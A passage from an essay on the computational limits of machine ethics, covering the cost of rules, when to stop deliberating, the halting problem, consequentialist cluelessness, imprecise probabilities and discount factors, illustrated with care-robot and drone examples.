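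So the principle that takes little computation is the one a machine can apply without predicting what an action causes. This may explain the apparent conflict with Reynolds, because the computation a duty takes depends on how much the machine has to work out before applying it.

### Are rules cheaper?

Stenseke accepts that a machine can follow a rule such as "in situation X, do Y" in constant time if it has stored the right response to every situation. This saves time but uses more memory. A robot that describes its situation with 30 yes-or-no facts would need over a billion entries.

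Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, measured how much computation a program saves by storing the best action as a rule. They simulated ten situations, each with several possible actions whose consequences had random values from −40 to +40. One program tried every action and then compared all the recorded values each time a situation recurred. Another also tried every action, but stored the best one as a rule. Both reached the best possible values, and the rule-storing program used a twentieth of the computation.

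The saving was so large because the same ten situations kept recurring and their values never changed. Like the model-free care robot, the programs had to perform harmful actions to learn how bad those actions were.

Other duties require a lot of calculation each time. "Treat others as you would like others to treat you" takes little computation if the machine considers only its own preferences. If it considers everyone else's, then two possible actions, five preferences per person and eight billion people require 80 billion checks. A machine might instead look for rules that would work best if everyone followed them. In game theory, this means finding the equilibrium with the highest total benefit, where an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Finding one is NP-hard in general. Many logics for reasoning about obligations are also intractable,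 and a version of one is undecidable, although researchers have built a fast logic by limiting what it can express.

Stenseke concludes that the common claim that deontology is computationally simpler is often false, and that the question has no straightforward answer. That seems right. Following a rule takes little computation if a designer has already done the forecasting and the machine can easily recognise when the rule applies.

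### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

Stenseke "firmly" concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible. This follows, assuming P ≠ NP, if a perfect machine must be guaranteed to find the exact best action quickly in every situation that anyone could describe. Such a machine would be impossible even if P = NP, because those situations could still include undecidable problems and oracles whose answers follow no pattern.

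But these worst-case results show only that any method will struggle with some problems, which a care robot may not meet in ordinary use. As Stenseke notes, intractability hardly matters when the problem is small, and a robot with four possible actions needs at most 64 questions.

Real problems also tend to have structure that reduces the number of questions. If the robot's ten actions form five pairs, and actions affect each other only within a pair, it needs three questions per pair, or 15 in all, instead of 1,023. This works only if the designer has grouped the actions correctly. If lighting the gas heater and sealing the window are in different pairs, the robot will never check what happens when it does both. Stenseke similarly points out that restrictions that make calculation fast in Bayesian networks may also leave out real causes.

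A program can also use sampling, which means simulating a random selection of possible futures and taking the average instead of adding up every one. If an action has a 1% chance of causing harm, 10,000 simulated futures will usually give an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of that, whether the model has ten variables or ten thousand. Rare disasters are harder to detect. If a disaster has a one in 10,000 chance of happening, there is a 90% chance that it won't appear in any of 1,000 simulations. Simple sampling is also poor at reasoning backwards from unusual evidence, because the program has to throw away every simulated future that doesn't match the evidence.

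The robot often doesn't need an accurate answer. In the original medicine example, the robot should call the nurse if the probability is anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, so a more exact estimate within that range wouldn't change its action.

Stenseke focuses on exact solutions partly because an approximation needs its own moral justification. If the best outcome is worth 100 and the approximate method guarantees only 50, somebody has to explain why 50 is acceptable. This demand is fair, but it applies to people too, since nobody compares all 9,864,100 ways of arranging ten actions before acting. The impossibility of perfect decisions is therefore no reason to prefer a person's decision to a machine's. Stenseke recommends that developers aim for the best that limited resources allow, and proposes that a moral theory, insofar as it is meant to guide action, should set an agent only problems it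 can feasibly solve. A consequentialist who offers only a criterion of rightness can accept that condition, because it applies to the decision procedure.

### When to stop deliberating

A consequentialist has good reason not to insist on the best action, because deliberating takes time and whatever happens in the meantime is a consequence of deliberating. Farquhar (2004) studied planning problems in which the time and resources spent on decisions count towards the quality of the result, and the agent usually has to start acting before it can find the best complete plan.

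Suppose the resident has collapsed, and each minute of delay lowers a plan's value by 3. The robot's best plan so far is worth 60, and it estimates a 50% chance that another minute of searching would find one worth 20 more. Searching has an expected gain of 0.5 × 20 − 3 = 7, so the robot should continue. Later, it has a plan worth 80 and only a 30% chance of improving it by 5 in another minute. The expected gain is now 0.3 × 5 − 3 = −1.5, so the robot should act, even though it probably hasn't found the best plan.

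A simpler method is satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. Stenseke and Balkenius also tested a program that repeated any action already known to have a positive value. It was much faster than the program that compared everything, but the actions it chose had lower values. With that threshold, a robot would accept an action worth 1 even if the next one on its list was worth 40. A low threshold is fine when little is at stake, but not for a decision such as choosing a drug.

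Searching longer can also mislead a robot whose forecasts are poor. Say 100 plans are all really worth 50, and the robot's estimates typically miss by about 10 in either direction. The plan that looks best will then appear to be worth about 75, because it is the one the robot overestimated most. The robot would do better to spend the extra time checking a few plans carefully than considering more plans.

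The calculation about the collapsed resident also takes time. If the robot had to decide whether each calculation was worthwhile before starting it, that decision would need an earlier one, and the robot could never begin. It also can't avoid this problem by always finding the ideal amount of deliberation, because dividing thinking time between several problems is itself NP-hard in general.

The regress stops if the robot follows some policy without first deliberating about it. Its designer could test various time limits on past cases, then allow two seconds of deliberation for a fall and ten minutes for the weekly shopping. A consequentialist can defend this policy by its results, without showing that the robot first proved it best. The designer also had to stop testing at some point, perhaps because the budget ran out. There may therefore be a better policy, but that doesn't make this one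 irrational to use.

### Does the halting problem rule out moral machines?

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will finish or run for ever. Suppose a checker could do this. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, continues for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it won't. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no perfect checker can exist.

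Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses Turing's halting result against machines that infer their moral principles from data. In the thought experiment, such a machine controls a military drone committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. The drone has decided to bomb an airbase when civilians gather beside it. It has to reconsider, and if it reaches no new decision it will carry on with the strike. By Turing's result, no "Moral Checking Machine" can determine in every case whether the drone's program will finish. Passamonti argues that a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances, and that a machine that might go on calculating for ever is therefore not a moral agent.

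Turing proved that no single checker can tell for every program whether it will finish, but a programmer can easily write one that provably does, for instance by having it compare exactly 50 plans and then stop. Learning from data doesn't change this. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each input, so its designers can know that it will finish even if they don't know what it will choose.

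The drone could also have a timer. If the program has found no answer after two seconds, a separate circuit cuts it off and the drone takes the best action found so far, or a default such as aborting the strike. This guarantees an answer, but not the best one. Passamonti's own definition requires an agent to decide within the time available, and a program that took a century to finish would fail the civilians as badly as one that never finished. Nobody needs to solve the halting problem to find out whether a program finishes in two seconds, because they can run it for that long and see.

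Passamonti might reply that a drone that aborts because it ran out of time hasn't made a moral decision. That may be true if being a moral agent requires a fresh judgement every time, but then a surgeon who falls back on her training in an emergency hasn't made one either. Passamonti assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision, but people sometimes freeze.

In the thought experiment, the civilians are in danger because the default is to continue. Aborting is the safer default for a drone sent to bomb an airbase, but not for one intercepting a missile aimed at a city. Choosing a default therefore requires predicting its consequences, as it does for a care robot that stops whenever no rule fits. The cases in which the program runs out of time are likely to be the hardest to predict.

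## How far into the future must the machine look?

Winfield's rescue robot looked only ten seconds ahead, which kept its computation manageable. Classic utilitarianism, by contrast, counts all of an action's consequences, including those centuries later, and nobody can predict most of them. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, because the agent has no adequate basis for judging which action has the better total consequences.

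G. E. Moore raised this question in *Principia Ethica* in 1903. He tentatively suggested that an action's effects diminish over time, so the later ones will probably not outweigh an obvious difference in the immediate effects, but he said moralists still needed to establish this. In 1973 J. J. C. Smart wrote more confidently that remote effects approach zero "like the furthermost ripples on a pond". If that were true, a machine could stop predicting effects once they became small.

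*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) argues that even a trivial act probably has large effects far into the future. When someone helps an old lady across the road, the rest of both their journeys is timed slightly differently, and they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, who lives a different life and has different descendants. The number of people whose existence depends on the crossing grows with each generation. A care robot that holds a door for a visitor could have effects just as large.

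James Lenman used such cases against consequentialism in 2000. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out the argument. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, and we can foresee only a tiny fraction of them, then we can hardly ever tell whether an act is right. We could not even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, because it also changed who was later born. But we can tell that he acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

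One reply is to count fewer things as consequences. On this view, another person's free choice breaks the causal chain, so nothing the child does is a consequence of the crossing. This would make a robot's forecasts much shorter, but it excuses too much. A robot could hand a carving knife to a man threatening his wife without having to predict a stabbing, because the stabbing would be his free choice.

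### What happens when unknown effects cancel

Greaves uses the theory of random walks to show that the good and bad remote effects of an action cancel out only partly. If an action has a million remote effects, each independently as likely to add 1 to the value of the world as to subtract 1, their total has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √1,000,000 = 1,000. Most of the effects cancel, but the remainder is typically in the hundreds, and it tends to grow with the number of effects.

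If action A is better than action B by 5 in the near term, and the difference in their remote effects follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000, A turns out better overall in only about 50.2% of cases. Greaves accepts that we can never be much more than 50% confident about which of two acts will actually have the better consequences.

A's expected advantage is 5 + 0 = 5, the same as it would be without remote effects. The unknown effects make the final result almost unpredictable, but they give the robot no reason to prefer B. So a consequentialist who judges acts by their expected consequences can avoid Lenman's conclusion. The MIT notes add that a human life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake.

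This also reduces the forecasting that Feldman thought expected value required. As Greaves points out, we need only the difference between two acts' expected values to choose between them, not the expected value of each.

*Clues for consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) replies with a statistical argument that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't follow each action's effects. If a robot faces the choice above a million times and the remote effects are independent, always choosing A has an expected advantage of 5 million, with a standard deviation of 1 million. A single choice of A has only about an even chance of turning out better, but the policy is almost certain to do better overall. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because all the choices affect the same future.

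Lenman objected that the mean of 0 is an assumption. It relies on the principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. This principle can produce contradictions. If all we know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the probability that it is red seems to be one half if the possibilities are red and not red, but one in ten if we list ten colours.

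Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle needs limits. A person who knows only that a coin is about to be flipped should not be 90% sure of heads, and the statistics behind medical trials often rely on similar reasoning. Every story in which helping the old lady leads to a future dictator has an exact counterpart in which not helping her does, and it would be odd to find one more probable than the other. This seems right, and it means a machine can ignore such effects without predicting them.

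### When there are reasons on both sides

The reply depends on that symmetry, and Greaves thinks many important choices lack it. For example, charities that hand out insecticide-treated bed nets save children from malaria at low cost. The usual calculation counts the deaths prevented among children under five. But saving children also affects population size, because they may later have children themselves and because parents may have fewer children when more survive. People disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad. Foreign funding might also weaken a government's own health service.

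Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. We have reasons to think that the further effects of one action would tend to be much better, reasons to think the same of the other action, and no clear way to weigh them. The arguments that the world is overpopulated are not mirror images of the arguments that it is underpopulated, so the principle of indifference does not apply. The principle does apply in the old lady example, which is a case of simple cluelessness.

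Greaves finds the same structure in everyday decisions, such as whether to have children or give up caffeine. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) adds that even getting up early might make someone more productive, which could affect the distant future in ways we can reason about. It would be a striking coincidence if all such considerations balanced exactly. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (Yim, 2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails altogether, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

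For machines, the scale of use can matter as much as the type of action. When one care robot calls a nurse, most of the call's remote effects resemble those of helping the old lady. If a manufacturer programs a million robots to call a nurse whenever unsure, the calls could exhaust nurses or persuade governments to hire more. A designer has reasons to expect each outcome but no agreed way to weigh those reasons.

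### Choosing without exact probabilities

In such cases the evidence may be too weak to justify a single probability. One can instead use a set of probabilities, called imprecise credences. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a donor who can pay for bed nets or grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The nets are worth 10 to one child and the wish is worth 1 to another. The future is worth −100 if people use up the world's resources and 50 if they don't. The probability that they do is 0.3 if the donor grants the wish, but anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if she buys the nets.

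The wish has an expected value of 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. The expected value of the nets ranges from 10 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 15 to 10 + 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −60. The nets are better than the wish only if the probability of running out is below 0.36.

A machine would need a rule for choosing from such a range. Thorstad and Mogensen find fault with all the rules they consider:

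| Rule | Result for the donor | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Permit any action that is best on at least one probability in the set | both permitted | permits almost anything |
| Permit only an action that is best on every probability | neither permitted | often forbids everything |
| As above, but call an action undecided if it is best on only some probabilities | both undecided | gives no guidance |
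| Average the lowest and highest expected values | wish (6 against −22.5) | ignores everything between the extremes |

Their example of the first problem is that an agent could spend the day poisoning pigeons in the park instead of going to work, because this has the best long-term effects under some probability assignments. Mogensen (2020) argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that a similarly permissive rule conflicts with many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources. Greaves thinks the third rule best captures the discomfort people feel in these situations, but a robot still has to do something when its program returns "undecided".

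Kollin and colleagues suggest bracketing, which means leaving out whatever we are clueless about. In the donor's case, this removes the future from the comparison, and the nets win by 10 to 1. They develop two versions. The one they reject can lead an agent to choose an action even though another would turn out better whatever happens. Both versions can rank actions in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An agent with such preferences might pay for a series of swaps and end up where it started, but Kollin and colleagues show how an agent facing a sequence of choices can avoid this.

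Bracketing would give a robot a principled reason to concentrate on the people it can clearly help. But bracketing ignores the future even though, for all the donor knows, buying the nets makes disaster 80% likely. Being unsure whether an action will harm somebody is usually a reason to be careful, whereas bracketing treats it as a reason to leave that person out of the decision.

### Horizons and discount factors

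Engineers usually use a simpler limit, a fixed look-ahead, under which effects count fully up to some point and not at all afterwards. A machine that looks a week ahead gives no credit for preventing a harm due in eight days, and it may score postponing a harm by a week the same as preventing it.

The other common method is a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write consequentialism in this form, where the agent chooses the action with the highest

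Σₜ γᵗ × E[v(sₜ₊₁)]

Here v(sₜ₊₁) is the value of the state of the world one step after time t, and E is the expected value. At γ = 0 only the immediate result counts, and at γ = 1 all times count equally. At γ = 0.99, an effect 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and an effect 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%.

How quickly γ discounts an effect in real time depends on how long a step is. If a robot takes one step per second, γ = 0.99 reduces an effect to 37% of its weight in under two minutes. At one step per day, the same reduction takes more than three months. An engineer who speeds up the robot's control loop without changing γ therefore makes it more short-sighted, perhaps without realising it. With one-second steps, γ would have to be about 0.99999998 for an effect one year away to keep half its weight.

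There are three ways to understand such a number, and they justify different things.

If γ is read as a moral judgement, it means that later welfare matters less because it is later. Suppose a robot can avoid a harm of 10 now by causing a harm of 1,000 in 500 steps' time. The robot weights the later harm at 1,000 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 6.6, so it causes the later harm, even if that harm is certain. At 1% a year, one life today would count as much as about 150 lives five centuries from now. In 1928, the philosopher Frank Ramsey called such discounting "ethically indefensible". Card and Smith also doubt that there is a good moral reason for it, and compare it to caring less about people because they live far away.

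A discount factor can instead represent uncertainty. A handrail helps the resident only while she lives in the house. If there is a 1% chance each month that she moves out, the probability that she still lives there after t months is 0.99ᵗ. This is a good reason to discount the handrail's benefits, unless the robot's predictions already include the chance that she moves, in which case discounting would count the same uncertainty twice.

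Uncertainty about the future is a poor reason to discount everything at the same rate, because some distant effects are easier to predict than near ones. If a robot drills into asbestos, the dust may cause cancer 30 years later. Doctors know this risk well, but a monthly discount factor of γ = 0.99 would leave the cancer with less than 3% of its weight. Kollin and colleagues similarly argue against treating discounting as an answer to cluelessness, since people can be more clueless about an earlier effect than about a later one.

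The last reading is that γ is a convenience. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity without discounting, but to 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 when γ is 0.99. A program can then stop after 1,000 steps, because all later rewards add only about 0.004 to that total. Some simplification is reasonable, since planning with no final step is undecidable in general. But convenience justifies discounting only if discounting seldom makes the machine choose a worse action, or if the computation saved is worth the harm. Designers can partly check this by raising γ in simulations and seeing which decisions change.

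Card and Smith apply the question to programs that decide who gets a loan. Common tests of fairness compare, for example, how often the program approves older and younger applicants who would repay. Card and Smith observe that such tests measure only the immediate consequences of each decision (equivalent to γ = 0), and only those for the applicants. A loan may allow someone to start a business, or it may ruin her, and easy credit can damage a whole economy. But because the distant future is hard to predict, they want a high standard for any policy that imposes a definite burden now for a possible gain later.

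Some philosophers would ignore effects with tiny probabilities, whenever they occur. Thorstad and Mogensen object that nobody knows where to put the threshold. One in 1,000 would be too high. With a much lower threshold, people couldn't tell whether to ignore the chance that getting up early prevents a catastrophe.

### How much should a machine think about the far future?

Thorstad and Mogensen look for an answer by asking how agents should decide, rather than which action is best. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should build detailed models of the long-term effects. Someone with 500 dollars should let a better-equipped organisation decide, or use a rough model. Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should choose quickly, based on a few short-term effects. They argue that these verdicts can hold even if most of the expected value of all three choices lies in the far future.

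They give two main reasons. The first is that detailed forecasts take effort, which is worthwhile only when enough is at stake. This reason is weaker for a machine that can run a thousand simulations in seconds.

The other reason, which applies just as much to machines, is that a more complicated model can make worse predictions because it fits accidental patterns in its data. Thorstad and Mogensen give the example of predicting how many miles a car will last. The make and design are useful, but adding the driver's weight may make the predictions worse. A model of the next thousand years needs many such variables, and nobody can test it against observed results. Even someone who could wait for the results of choices like A and B, where the advantage is 5 and the standard deviation is 1,000, would need about 160,000 comparisons before the average difference was likely to be twice its standard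 error.

Lenman's argument can also apply to the choice of a decision rule, because a consequentialist who recommends a simple rule for its results still has to forecast them. Thorstad and Mogensen deny that a decision method is rational only if choosing it is rational, so they don't have to defend their rules by forecasting results. Their advice therefore rests largely on intuitions about the three cases. Those intuitions are plausible, but a designer who wants to justify a horizon purely by its consequences still lacks evidence about most of them.

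### Replies in 2026

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, has defended a more sweeping version of the problem, based on possibilities that nobody has thought of. Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, summarise its premises:

1. To prefer one action on impartial grounds, we need reason to think that its expected value is higher, in a broad sense.
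2. We should not represent that value with an exact number, or force ourselves to make a best guess when our understanding is too coarse.
3. Our understanding of actions' total consequences is too coarse, whether we use formal models or informal arguments.

The conclusion is that we have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. When a commenter questioned the case against exact probabilities, DiGiovanni answered that it is arbitrary to pick one probability over many others for no reason. The commenter replied that precise expected values work well for short-term decisions, and that long-term decisions are no different in principle. The commenter has a point about method, but we trust short-term forecasts partly because we can check them, and we can't check long-term ones.

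Tremlett and Aldred invited essays in response and received 76. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* that Elliott Thornley won first prize and a defence of bracketing won one of the second prizes. The three judges, who included DiGiovanni, withheld a further prize of up to $50,000, and according to the results post, the entries had not significantly changed their minds.

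In *The Journal of Ethics* (2026), Joe Slater discusses two other replies. A consequentialist could accept that we seldom know which acts are right, because this doesn't make the theory false. This reply is consistent but doesn't help a robot decide what to do. A consequentialist could also apply the theory to "closed scenarios", whose descriptions rule out any further effects. This has little practical use, since even a sealed computer simulation uses electricity and may affect when a researcher goes home.

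### Could better prediction solve the problem?

Better prediction would help with effects that are hard to foresee now but follow regular patterns. However, Card and Smith point out that small errors in measuring the present can grow until they spoil a forecast, even if the machine knows every causal law. If errors double each day, measuring the present a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

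Even slight foresight would change a machine's decisions a great deal. If the machine choosing between actions A and B could predict just 1% of the variation in their remote effects, the predicted part would have a standard deviation of 100, far larger than A's near-term advantage of 5. By always choosing the action that looks better overall, the machine would raise its expected gain over always choosing B from 5 to about 42. It would also reject A about 48% of the time, despite A's near-term advantage.

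That is an improvement only if the forecasts contain real information. If they are noise, the expected gain falls to about 2.6, because the machine gives up near-term benefits almost at random. People would struggle to tell a machine with informative forecasts from one with noisy forecasts, since both would often do worse in the short term and give distant benefits as the reason.

Some of what the machine would need to predict may not exist. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks that dubious foundations are a worse problem than cluelessness for theories about actual consequences. Comparing actual consequences requires a fact about how history would have gone if the agent had acted differently. If some events happen by chance, there may be no such fact, only probabilities of the different ways history could have gone.

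Research could resolve part of complex cluelessness too. Economists can study how birth rates respond when fewer children die. If their findings narrowed the donor's probability range from 0.3–0.8 to 0.3–0.35, the nets would be better at every probability in the range. But even with an exact forecast of how many people would be born and how well each would live, the machine would still need an evaluation function that specifies whether adding people to the world is good.
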